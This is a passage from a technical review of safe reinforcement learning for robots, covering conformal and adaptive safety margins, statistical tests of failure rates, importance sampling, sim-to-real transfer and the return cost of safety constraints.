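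The margin alone can also break exchangeability, because it changes how the controller acts, and the new actions produce errors unlike those in the calibration data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a command has the opposite of its predicted effect. The model predicts that the distance to a wall, x, changes at rate u, where u is the command, but x actually changes at rate −(1 + x)u.

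During calibration the controller always gives the same negative command, which moves the real system away from the wall, so there are no failures. The calibration produces some margin r. A CBF filter with this margin then requires a command u of at least r at the wall, because the model predicts that positive commands lead away from it. In reality, positive commands drive the system through the wall. The model's error there is 2u, which is at least 2r, twice what the margin allows for. A larger margin requires a larger command, so the system hits the wall harder.

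They address this by changing the controller gradually. After each update, they collect new episodes and recalculate the margin, adding an allowance for how much the next update could increase the error. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reweights past data instead, and chooses its margin based on how far errors exceed it as well as how often.

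Zhou and colleagues tested conformal margins on simulated cruise control. An episode was safe if the car always kept a gap of 3 m plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds. The tests varied the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the engine and brakes, without retraining the policies. Over 2,400 episodes, a filter with one model and no conformal margin kept 74.4% safe, compared with 94.3% for a filter with several models and an adaptive margin. Adding a fixed conformal margin and changing nothing else raised the share of safe episodes by 4.5 percentage points, so most of the 19.9-point difference did not come from the margin.

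The best result, 99.0%, came from a filter that enforced a barrier condition for all eight models at once, without a conformal margin. The default margin was only about 55% of the size that the proof requires, so the 94.3% is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

### Are fixed margins arbitrary and overcautious?

Designers rarely derive a fixed safety margin, such as 0.5 m, from a permitted failure rate, and the margin is the same in an empty hall and a crowded laboratory. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed a drawback of fixed margins on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. When the robot needed 75% of the available width of a passage, a planner with a fixed margin of 0.5 m treated the passage as blocked and stalled, while a planner with a learned margin got through. Neither planner went ahead when the robot needed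 90% of the width.

In a cluttered laboratory, the planner with the learned margin reached the goal in eight of ten runs and the planner with the fixed margin in six, but these are too few runs to establish a difference. The planners also differed in ways other than their margins.

Adaptive margins address the objection by growing where uncertainty is high and shrinking elsewhere. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, tested several on a tracked robot that had to follow a winding path past two obstacles on a raised platform. A standard path-following rule steered the robot, not a learned policy. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the uncertainty of this estimate varied during the run.

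| Margin | Time off the reference path | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 s | Fell off the platform |
| Fixed | 35.8 s | Stayed safe |
| Larger near obstacles and edges | 26.3 s | Broke the safety limit |
| Adjusted to the current position uncertainty | 16.6 s | Stayed safe |

The margin that depended only on the robot's position was safe in simulation but failed on the real robot because it did not adjust for changes in the position uncertainty. Adapting the margin therefore helps only if it follows the right quantity. Daş and colleagues do not report failure rates over repeated runs, so we can't tell from the table how reliable the best margin is.

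In Trakas and colleagues' adaptive method, the filter starts with a large margin that the designer knows to be safe, and tests smaller candidates while the robot operates. A miss is a step on which the barrier loss exceeds the candidate margin. In their example, which permits a miss rate of 10%, the evidence for a candidate starts at 1. The filter multiplies it by 1.05 after each step without a miss and by 0.55 after each miss. The filter may adopt the candidate once the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the miss rate were always 10% or more, the evidence would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often it was checked.

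They ran 200 simulated trips through a maze with each filter, this time permitting a miss rate of 30% per step:

| Filter | Average margin, as a share of the largest | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| Zero margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Adaptive margin | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Largest margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% |

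The adaptive margin avoided about half of the time that the largest margin added relative to a zero margin, but it allowed more violations. A violation means approaching an obstacle too fast, not necessarily hitting it. Still, a permitted violation rate of 30% per step gives almost no information about a whole trip. The guarantee also requires a known bound on how quickly the risk can rise after the test.

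Simpler adaptive methods give weaker guarantees. The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) controls only the average rate of misses over time, which allows a dangerous period if safer ones offset it. In the maze, a method with a similar target had nearly the same average margin and mission time as the adaptive filter. However, by a conservative count, that method's risk exceeded 30% at some point in 65.5% of trips.

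A fixed margin is less arbitrary when a designer chooses it by testing. In another of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, a fixed margin selected on separate development episodes kept 162 of 180 test episodes safe, while the adaptive margin kept 158 safe. Adaptation should help most when conditions vary in ways the robot can measure, as position uncertainty did on the platform.

A fixed margin can also cover errors in the learned parts of the system. In tests of a delivery robot, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) used a learned barrier and enlarged every obstacle by a fixed amount. The robot completed all ten courses, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The learned barrier value occasionally dipped below zero, but the extra space prevented a collision. Hu and colleagues also set a fixed minimum of 0.1 m for their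 learned margin. In simulation, removing the part of their method that ties the learned margin to the robot's actual clearance lowered the success rate from 78.3% to 63.3%.

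## What the guarantees cover and how failure rates are tested

"Provably safe" can mean several things when a paper applies it to controllers, and from some of these guarantees a designer learns little about the one controller that will be deployed.

| Claim | What the proof requires | Where practice most often departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The controllers produced during training are safe on average | Near-perfect optimisation between changes of λ | The designer keeps one controller, usually the last |
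| Training ends near a stationary point | Smooth functions and a safe starting controller | An untrained network is rarely safe |
| The returned controller is safe with high confidence, given enough samples | Few possible next states, and samples from the real system's dynamics | Robots have continuous states, and simulators contain errors |
| The controller passed a test on fresh episodes | Independent episodes under the conditions of use | Conditions change after the test |

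Chen and colleagues prove that Safe Primal-Dual is safe on average over the controllers produced during training. To get this guarantee, a designer would have to save all of those controllers, including early ones that may fail most of the time, and pick one at random for each episode.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, by Lu and Yi, contains examples of the other three claims. The guarantee for its policy-gradient method concerns a stationary point, where small changes to the network no longer help. The theorem bounds the expected size of the KKT residual, which is the sum of three quantities: how much small changes could still improve the Lagrangian, how far the failure probability exceeds the limit used in training, and how much penalty remains on limits that the controller stays below. If this bound is 1% and the permitted failure rate δ is also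 1%, the controller could still fail nearly twice as often as permitted. Making the residual ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

The certificates that Lu and Yi calculate from a learned model support a stronger claim because they apply to the controller the algorithm returns. The certificates require a small system and a simulator with the right probabilities.

A test on fresh episodes is valid however training went, even if the optimiser stopped at a poor solution or the critic was wrong. This makes it the most useful of the four for neural networks, although it can only reject bad controllers.

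### Safety while training is under way

A controller that is safe after training may have failed dangerously during it, and a test of the final controller does not count those failures. They harm nobody if training takes place in a simulator, but every one matters if it takes place on a real machine.

*SEVI* (2026) reports safety during training separately from the safety of the final controller. A robot learned to insert a USB plug in three independent three-hour sessions. The experimenters counted unsafe events throughout each session, then ran the final controller 50 more times. During training, the method had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than SQRL, an earlier method. The 50 final runs give only a rough estimate of the final controller's failure rate, since even 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

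*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated drone to avoid obstacles. Its method kept the violation rate low throughout training, while ordinary PPO with penalties for unsafe behaviour traded safety for return. Raising the penalties made PPO unstable. Because all the training took place in simulation, the low violation rate during training would matter most to someone who wanted to continue training on a real drone. The paper also includes real flights, but these were a demonstration and provide no failure rate.

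The guarantee about averages is more useful during training than afterwards, because it covers the controllers that ran during training. It still allows a long unsafe period if enough safe training follows.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a controller completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

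(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A controller that fails in 1% or more of episodes would complete 299 test episodes without a failure less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 by the same standard takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that a simulated robot broke none of its hard constraints in 5,000 episodes. By the rule of three, its failure rate under the simulated conditions is at most about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. However, 5,000 episodes without a failure are too few to distinguish a robot that fails once in 10,000 episodes from one that never fails.

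On real equipment the numbers quickly become impractical. An insulin pump would need 30,000 ten-day episodes, or about 820 years of patient time.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets through 30,000 episodes without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 284,000. The designer can allow some failures, but the test must then be longer. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so a test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 episodes to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. The designer has to choose the number of allowed failures and the test length in advance, because extending a test whenever it goes badly gives the controller extra chances to pass.

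Repeated episodes on the same patient are also not independent tests of how a controller will work for new patients. Fox and colleagues ran 9,000 test episodes on only 30 simulated patients, so for a question about new patients, the sample size is closer to 30. Even if those 30 were a random sample and a pump worked well for all of them, it could still fail to work well for as many as 9.5% of patients.

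### A cruder test and its missing verdict

Lu and Yi use a different calculation, which also works when some test episodes fail. They run

M = 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ²

fresh episodes for each constraint, rounded up, where m is the number of constraints, ζ is the accepted chance of error and ρ is the safety margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, every estimated failure rate then lies within ρ/2 of the true one with probability at least 1 − ζ. The algorithm accepts the controller if each estimate plus ρ/2 is at most δ.

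For one constraint, ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, M is about 73,800. This is far more than the 3/n rule needs, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for failure rates near 50%, where estimates are noisiest. If none of the 73,800 episodes failed, the test would certify only that the failure rate is at most 0.5%, while the 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.004%. The gap widens for rare failures, since the number of episodes needed grows with 1/ρ² for this test and with 1/δ for the 3/n rule. At δ = 0.01%, this test needs at least 184 million episodes to accept even a controller that never fails.

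In their worked example, δ was 13% and ρ was 0.35%. Training used 168 million episodes and produced 250,000 controllers. The algorithm then picked one at random and tested it on 602,267 fresh episodes. The estimated failure rate was 12.62%, and adding ρ/2 gave 12.79%, so the controller passed. At a failure rate this high, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would reach the same precision with about 138,000 episodes.

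When an estimate is too high, the algorithm returns "unresolved", which does not mean the controller is unsafe. A controller whose true failure rate is at most δ − ρ will pass with high probability. If the true rate is between δ − ρ and δ, the controller is safe, but the result may well be "unresolved". The rule limits false acceptances and leaves the designer to decide whether to train again, use a larger sample or keep the old controller.

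### Choosing the best of many controllers

If a test is inconclusive, the designer may be tempted to keep training and testing new controllers until one passes. Each test has up to a 5% chance of accepting a controller that is not safe enough, so the overall chance of accepting one grows with the number of tests.

Suppose 20 controllers each fail in 1% of episodes, and each takes a separate test of 299 episodes. The chance that at least one has a clean test is 64%. With 100 controllers, it is over 99%. If the designer selects a controller because its test was clean, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That confidence level doesn't hold here, because the rule assumes that the designer chose the controller before seeing the results.

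Testing all the controllers on the same episodes doesn't make up for rare conditions missing from the sample. If the sample happens to contain no late-night meals, every insulin pump that handles such meals badly looks safe. If the designer also trains the controller on the test episodes, it can adapt to their chance features, and the test is then a poor measure of how often the controller will fail on new episodes.

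One remedy is to use one set of episodes to choose the controller and a fresh set to test it, as Fox and colleagues did with their insulin pumps. The other is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at an error level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which takes about 600 episodes without a failure instead of 299. With 1,000 candidates, each needs about 990. The number of episodes per controller rises slowly, but the designer has to run them for every candidate and include abandoned candidates in the count.

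### Testing with rarer luck

When failures are rare, nearly all episodes in random testing end without one. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives the relative error of an estimated failure rate θ after n episodes as about 1/√(nθ). Since nθ is the expected number of failures, an estimate accurate to within about 10% takes 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.036% for a controller of the four-legged Go2 robot, so one failure takes about 2,800 simulated runs and 100 failures take about 280,000.

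Importance sampling lowers this number by reweighting test episodes in the same way that cross-entropy sampling reweights training episodes. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed episodes divided by the number of episodes.

Testing hard cases more often could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose all of the Go2's failures came from hard starting positions that naturally occur in 0.1% of runs, and that the robot failed in 36% of those runs. The overall failure rate would then be the reported 0.036%. If half of the test runs start from hard positions, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and observing 100 failures takes about 560 runs, roughly 500 times fewer than with natural starting positions. The hard positions in this example are invented, and a real tester would have to find them first.

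This kind of testing can miss failures that the tester didn't look for. Suppose the robot also falls in one out of every 1,000 ordinary starts, for some unrelated reason. Its true failure rate is then about 0.136%, nearly four times the estimate. Only 280 of the 560 test runs start from ordinary positions, so there is about a 76% chance that none of them ends in such a fall. If one does, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 0.4%. The estimator is correct on average, but most tests would give an estimate that is far too low.

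A test that never sampled ordinary positions could not find this failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the test distribution has to cover every condition under which failure can occur. The Go2 paper meets this requirement by mixing in some ordinary sampling. This makes it possible to find the failure but, as the example shows, doesn't make finding it likely.

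Methods that learn where to sample can make the problem worse, because they concentrate on the failures they have already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions. An adaptive search can easily miss the third, which biases the estimated probability. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates a search that targets both of two failure regions but wastes many samples on the improbable space between them.

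The 3/n rule doesn't apply to weighted episodes either. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that a few simulations may give an unbiased estimate without showing how reliable it is, and proposes a bound for finite samples.

The charging-station paper uses a more cautious method, a control variate. A classifier predicts which conditions lead to failure, but the test still samples conditions at their natural frequencies. If the sample contains more predicted failures than usual, the method lowers the estimated failure rate to compensate. The estimate stays unbiased however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier does little to reduce the number of test episodes needed.

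### When conditions change

Each test described so far gives a failure rate for the conditions it sampled. As with conformal margins, if the distribution of those conditions shifts by ε in total variation, the failure rate can rise by up to ε. A shift of 1% could therefore raise the failure rate of a controller certified at 0.01% to as much as 1.01%, about 100 times the certified rate.

Small errors at each step can add up to such a shift. *SPoRt* (2025) extends a tested limit to altered dynamics by multiplying it by a factor for every step. Over 100 steps, a tested limit of 0.1% becomes 0.27% if each factor is 1.01, and about 13% if each is 1.05. The designer must know how large the factors can be.

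One practical response is to test controllers under several conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026) ran each controller of a simulated car for 10,000 episodes at each of nine combinations of mass and friction, with a Bonferroni correction for the nine tests. A controller passed if the upper confidence limit on how often it exceeded its cost budget was at most 5% of episodes. With three-quarters of the normal mass, a PPO controller exceeded the budget in 19.3% of episodes at low friction and 20.0% at normal friction. The upper limits were 20.3% and 20.9%, so it clearly failed. However, ordinary PPO isn't trained to stay within a cost budget, so the lighter car may not be the main reason it failed.

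*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows that a change in mass can affect how often a safety filter intervenes. At 70% of its normal mass, a simulated pendulum swung faster than the filter's model predicted, and the filter intervened on about 30% of steps. At 130%, it intervened on 5%. For a quadrotor with a 9-degree safety margin, the filter intervened on at most 0.2% of steps in both cases. Interventions are not failures, but a controller that relies on its filter as often as the lighter pendulum's did has less protection if the filter is wrong.

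Harder surroundings can have a milder effect. The simulated lunar robot broke one of its soft constraints 11.7% of the time on the easiest hills and 15.1% on the hardest. It broke another 5.2% of the time on the easiest hills and 8.2% on the hardest.

### From simulation to hardware

Moving a controller from simulation to a real robot changes many things at once. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of controllers for a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training. The controllers met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots.

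Averaging can explain such a result. Suppose a robot's cost is 10 under 90% of the simulated settings and 100 under the rest. Its average cost is 19, which meets a limit of 25. But if the real robot's motors resemble the bad settings, its cost is 100 in every episode.

Safety doesn't always get worse when a controller moves from simulation to a real robot. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained a wheeled Jackal robot with a limit on conditional value at risk, then ran 500 trials in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, but the unsafe rate barely changed, from 0.9% to 0.8%. If these rates count trials, four real trials were unsafe, and the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse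 in safety, but the unsafe rate may still have doubled.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot with a safety shield that overrides dangerous actions succeeded in 61.1% of 18 real-world episodes and had no collisions. Without the shield, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. In one run, the position tracker gave a wrong location and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided the obstacles.

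The Jackal performed its task worse on hardware but was not measurably less safe, and the shielded robot avoided collisions even when it failed at its task. These results don't justify expecting the same in general, because the Jackal's laboratory matched its simulator and 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of 15%. The controllers that failed on the race car and the Go1 had no such protection against model error, but those tests were even smaller, with five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

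### Training for the worst plausible model

Distributionally robust training replaces the single simulator with a set U of possible systems and requires the limit to hold in all of them:

highest expected cost over all systems in U ≤ d

A controller that is safe on every system in U is safe on the real system if U contains it. The same reasoning applies to a limit on failure probability or conditional value at risk. As with the adversary's budget in conditional value at risk, the guarantee depends on whether the set covers the errors that actually occur. A small set may leave out the real robot, and a large one may include systems so difficult that no useful controller is safe on all of them.

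Finding the worst system at every update is also expensive. As and colleagues therefore use a penalty, based on the following bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × (average distance between simulated and real next states)

L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. The distance is unknown, because nobody has the real dynamics. SPiDR, their method, estimates it from disagreement:

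1. It takes a group of simulators with different physical properties, such as friction or mass.
2. At each training step, it gives all of them the same state and action.
3. It measures how much their predicted next states differ.
4. It adds a multiple of this variance to the step's cost and trains the controller as usual.

The controller then avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends strongly on the unknown properties. With this penalty, the controllers stayed within their cost limits on both real robots in the same small number of trials. In six simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SPiDR stayed within the limit every time, while ordinary domain randomisation never did.

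The proof assumes that the mismatch is bounded, that future cost changes smoothly with the state, that the multiple is large enough and that some controller can meet the stricter limit. The designer can't check the first three without data from the real system. Disagreement between simulators is also an imperfect sign of error. If every simulator leaves out ice, their predictions for an icy road will agree, and the penalty will be small even though they are all wrong. SPiDR did meet its limit in a racing task whose test simulator included effects missing from training, but nothing ensures that an omitted effect will show up as disagreement about something else.

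### Testing a new controller before it acts

A designer who already has a safe controller in use can decide whether a new one is safe without relying on the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) tests the new controller on episodes recorded by the old one. The method, Dejavu, trains the new controller in simulation, then reweights the recorded costs. If the new controller is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, the weight is multiplied by 1.2.

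These factors multiply, so 20 such steps give a weight of 38. The candidate has to behave much like the old controller, or a few episodes will dominate the estimate. Dejavu also caps the weights, which makes the candidate look safer than it is when the cap takes effect. The tester can detect this because the average weight should be 1 and falls below 1 when the cap reduces any weights.

Repeated updates bring back the problem of repeated tests. If each test has a 5% chance of error, these chances add up to 100% after 20 tests and the guarantee is empty. Tangri and Calliess fix one error budget for the controller's whole life. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the budget, the next a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. Dejavu improves on this by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. It also allows the result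 to be checked as data arrive without invalidating it. The designer must not use the old controller's real-world data to train or choose the candidate.

The experimenters compared four methods on three tasks, with 20 training runs per method on each task. The "real" environment was itself a simulation, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Dejavu stayed within its lifetime error limit on all three tasks. An older testing method was also safe but hardly improved its controller. Constrained Policy Optimization, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed controllers that exceeded the cost limit. With its penalty tuned for each environment, SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu.

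Dejavu's guarantee concerns expected cost, so it would cover the probability of failure only if the designer set the cost to 1 for a failed episode and 0 otherwise. A poor simulator can't invalidate the test, though it can produce candidates that need far more real data to pass. The method assumes that episodes are independent and that the real system stays the same, so the guarantee would not cover a car whose brakes wear out after the test.

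## What safety costs in average performance

The *performance cost of safety* is the best expected return any controller could reach without the safety requirement, minus the expected return of the controller trained with it. For the three invented controllers, a 1% limit on the probability of failure changes the choice from A to C and lowers mean return by 4.5 points, from 94 to 89.5. Only B meets a limit of 50 on the average damage in the worst 5% of episodes, and its mean return is 5.45 points below A's.

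### Can the cost be negative?

In theory it can't:

1. The best return without the requirement is the highest among all controllers.
2. The requirement rules out some controllers and adds none.
3. The highest return among those that remain can equal the original one but not exceed it.

If a cautious controller had the best average performance, unrestricted training would select it anyway. This assumes that training finds the best controller available and that the controller is then used in the conditions it was trained in.

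An experiment by Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shows how far training can fall short of the best controller. They trained a simulated ball and a simulated car on three tasks each: moving down a corridor under a speed limit, circling inside boundaries, and reaching goals among obstacles. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the target was for 95% of them to be safe throughout. All three versions of the training raised λ while the controller was below this target, but they differed in when the controller earned λ as a bonus:

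- The expected-cost version paid it after every safe step.
- The windowed version paid it after every step that completed six safe steps in a row.
- The direct version, which corresponds to the exact chance constraint, paid it once, at the end of an episode with no unsafe step.

The direct version had the lowest return of the three on all six tasks, although it should do best because it looks for the highest return among all controllers that meet the target. On four of the tasks the windowed version was also safer than the direct version, so its higher return there did not come from failing more often. For the ball in the corridor, the windowed version had a return of 379.9 with 87% of episodes safe, and the direct version had 3.1 with 61% safe. The direct version's bonus comes only if nothing goes wrong for 200 steps, so it provides very little signal for training.

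A safety requirement could beat unrestricted training in the same way if it happened to make a task easier to learn, but here the controllers trained without any requirement had the highest return on every task.

The other assumption fails when conditions change after training. Suppose A and B both fail more often in real use than they did in the simulator, by the same factor. A still has the higher mean if failures are twice as common (88 against 87.1), but B has the higher mean if they are three times as common (85.65 against 82). The means are equal at a factor of about 2.2. The theory still holds, because a designer who knew the real failure rates could have chosen B without any safety requirement. The requirement helps here because the designer didn't know those rates.

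Daş and colleagues drove a tracked robot along a raised platform, and it spent less time off its path with an adaptive safety margin than with none. This is only a partial example, because the robot did not use a learned policy. A proper test would train controllers with and without the safety requirement and compare their returns under conditions absent from both controllers' training.

### Four sources of loss

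Designers often train under something stricter than the requirement they care about, and training then falls short of the best controller even for that. The performance cost of safety can therefore be split into four parts:

R₀ − R₄ = (R₀ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − R₃) + (R₃ − R₄)

R₀ is the best return without a safety requirement, and R₁ is the best return with it. R₂ is the best return when a surrogate replaces the requirement, and R₃ is the best return when the designer also adds a margin for limited data. R₄ is the return of the controller that training produces.

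| Source of loss | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The requirement itself (R₀ − R₁) | A looser limit, or better options for the controller, such as stronger brakes, better sensors or a memory of past costs |
| A surrogate stricter than the requirement (R₁ − R₂) | Limiting the failure probability directly, or a less strict surrogate |
| The margin for limited data (R₂ − R₃) | More data, or a statistical test that wastes less of it |
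| Inefficient training (R₃ − R₄) | More frequent feedback, better exploration, longer training |

The first three parts can't be negative as long as each problem is stricter than the one before. The last part can be negative if the trained controller breaks its limit and earns a higher return than any compliant controller could.

A small synthetic problem in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* shows how large these parts can be. The controller makes eight decisions in a row. The safe option always earns 0.45, while the risky one earns between 0.72 and 0.87 but is more likely to cause a breakdown, which ends the run. At most 13% of runs may fail. Without that limit, the best policy is to always take the risky option, and about 21% of runs fail. The first return below is calculated from the published rewards and probabilities.

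| Controller | Return | Loss compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best without a requirement | 5.10 | – |
| Best with at most 13% failures | 4.40 | 0.70, from the requirement |
| Chosen under an expected-cost surrogate | 3.91 | 0.50, almost all from the surrogate |

With eight million samples for each combination of state and action, using the surrogate lowers the return by another 11% and provides more safety than the designer required. With the same data, the method that limits the failure probability directly came within 0.004 of the best controller, so lack of data can explain little of the surrogate's loss.

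These controllers always choose the same action in a given state. If the controller may choose at random, the best return under the 13% limit rises to about 4.51, and the limit reduces the return by 0.59 instead of 0.70. Lu and Yi trained randomised controllers with their policy-gradient method, using a stricter limit of 12.3% as a margin. The final controller from training returned 4.36 and failed in 12.8% of runs, so the margin and inefficient training together reduced the return by about 0.15. The controller that the algorithm picked at random for its safety test had a lower return of 4.30.

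Reducing one part can increase another. Chen and Paternain's direct version has no surrogate, and it trained worst. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses a very strict surrogate to make training steadier. It bounds the failure probability with Cantelli's inequality, which requires a very wide margin. With δ = 1%, a budget of 25 and a standard deviation of 2, the controller's average cost can be at most about 5, whereas the limit would be about 20 if costs followed a bell curve. The estimate used in the bound stays stable when failures are rare, whereas failure counts and estimates of conditional value at risk (CVaR) become erratic.

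### A battery on a power grid

Lu and Yi also measured two of the four parts separately, on a simulated power network with 14 connection points. The controller decides whether a 48 MWh battery charges, discharges or stays idle, based on its charge level, the time of day and the demand for electricity. The reward is the operating benefit, and the overload is how far the most heavily loaded line exceeds its capacity. An episode fails if its total discounted overload is above 0.30, and at most 15% of episodes may fail.

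The surrogate constraint comes from Markov's inequality and caps the expected overload at 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. With perfect knowledge of the system, the best controller returns 4.46376 under the chance constraint and 4.45525 under the surrogate, even though only the surrogate method is allowed to choose between controllers at random. The difference is 0.0085, or about 0.2%, and more data would not remove it.

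The loss from limited data does disappear. Lu and Yi repeated the learning 60 times at each sample size:

- With up to 1,000 samples per state–action pair, the certificates were too cautious to approve any controller.
- Between 1,500 and 3,500 samples, the approved controller was always one that returned 4.45213, or 0.0116 less than the best.
- With 4,000 samples, 52 of the 60 trials found the best controller, and with 5,000 all of them did.

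The surrogate method gave a worse result and needed more data. It approved nothing with 10,000 samples or fewer, averaged 4.45271 with 20,000, and was still slightly short of its own optimum with a million.

The 0.2% loss is not necessarily typical, since the surrogate reduced the average return by 11% in the eight-decision problem. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale starts. Lu and Yi rescaled the operating benefit to lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Adding one point to every step's reward would leave the choice of controller unchanged but raise every return by 6.67, shrinking the percentage loss to less than 0.1%. The experiment compares only 145 candidate controllers, nearly all of them simple rules that charge and discharge at set thresholds. It gives no return for the best controller without a requirement, so it doesn't show how much the 15% limit itself lowers the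 return.

### Reading a return–safety curve

Training under a single limit gives only one combination of return and safety, so Chen and colleagues trained controllers for their navigation task with many different fixed penalties to see the whole trade-off. They ran each controller for 500 test episodes and plotted the share of safe episodes against the average return. One set of controllers earned a bonus for the average fraction of safe steps, as under an expected-cost limit, and the other earned a bonus for the probability that the whole episode was safe.

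In both sets, the return fell as safety rose. At the same level of safety, the controllers trained on the probability had a higher return overall. This agrees with the theory, in which the expected-cost surrogate is stricter than necessary by an amount bounded by λδT/(T+1).

On a chart of average return against failure rate, the useful comparison is between controllers with the same failure rate. A controller with both a higher return and fewer failures than another is better. If one has the higher return and the other fails less often, the chart alone isn't enough to rank them, because the ranking depends on how much return the designer would give up to avoid a failure. The slope of the curve shows how much return falls with the next improvement in safety.

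Each point's horizontal position is also uncertain. If 95% of episodes are safe, 500 test episodes measure that rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to compare controllers at 90% and 95%, but testing at a failure rate of 0.1% would require far more episodes.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one round obstacle, episodes of 100 steps instead of 20, and a controller with far fewer adjustable parameters. Return again fell less under the probability constraint. The bound on the surrogate's loss had shrunk as safety increased in the first task, but here it did not shrink noticeably. They attribute this to the simpler controller, which needed larger penalties to reach the same safety. That is plausible, but the changes to the obstacle and episode length may also have contributed.

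Making a controller safer doesn't always lower its average performance much. In Chen and colleagues' lunar-landing task, the unconstrained controller often descended fast even though the task didn't require it. SPG-Actor-Critic had the highest share of safe episodes, and its return was close to that of unconstrained training. SPG-REINFORCE was safer than the expected-cost method and had a similar return.

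### Comparisons at unequal failure rates

All of Chen and Paternain's constrained controllers had the same 95% target, but only two of the 18 combinations of task and method reached it. Comparing their returns directly would reward some methods for missing the target. In three cases, two methods ended within one percentage point of each other, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Task | Safe episodes | Higher return | Lower return |
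|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a corridor | 60–61% | Expected cost, 373.8 | Direct, 3.1 |
| Car in a corridor | 87–88% | Windowed, 230.3 | Direct, 71.2 |
| Car reaching goals | 88–89% | Windowed, 1.69 | Expected cost, 1.18 |

For the car driving in circles, no two versions had matching failure rates. The windowed version returned 63.7, the expected-cost version 54.9 and the direct version 26.9. The direct version returned the least but was the only one to meet the target, failing in 4% of episodes against 18% and 25% for the other two. These figures don't show what the other two would have returned at a failure rate of 4%.

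*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, gives a small example of the trade-off between safety and average return. A traveller can take a route with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, or one of two routes with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. The cost limit is 4. A method that never allows an episode over the limit always takes the first route, for a return of 3. Jiang and colleagues call this method too conservative, because two methods that limit only the expected cost average a return of 4. However, those two methods exceed the limit in 20% of episodes. Whether the extra point of return justifies this depends on the consequences of exceeding the limit.

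The expected-cost limit would even allow a controller that takes the first route half the time, for a return of 5.5. As with controllers A and B, training with a fixed penalty does not find this mixture.

The same numerical limit can also be stricter for one measure than for another. The average cost of the worst episodes is never below the average cost of all episodes, so a CVaR limit of 10 is at least as strict as an expected-cost limit of 10. Keswani and colleagues prove that, with the same batch of episodes, threshold and step size, λ is at least as high after training under CVaR as under expected cost. A lower return under CVaR may therefore reflect a stricter requirement rather than a worse method.

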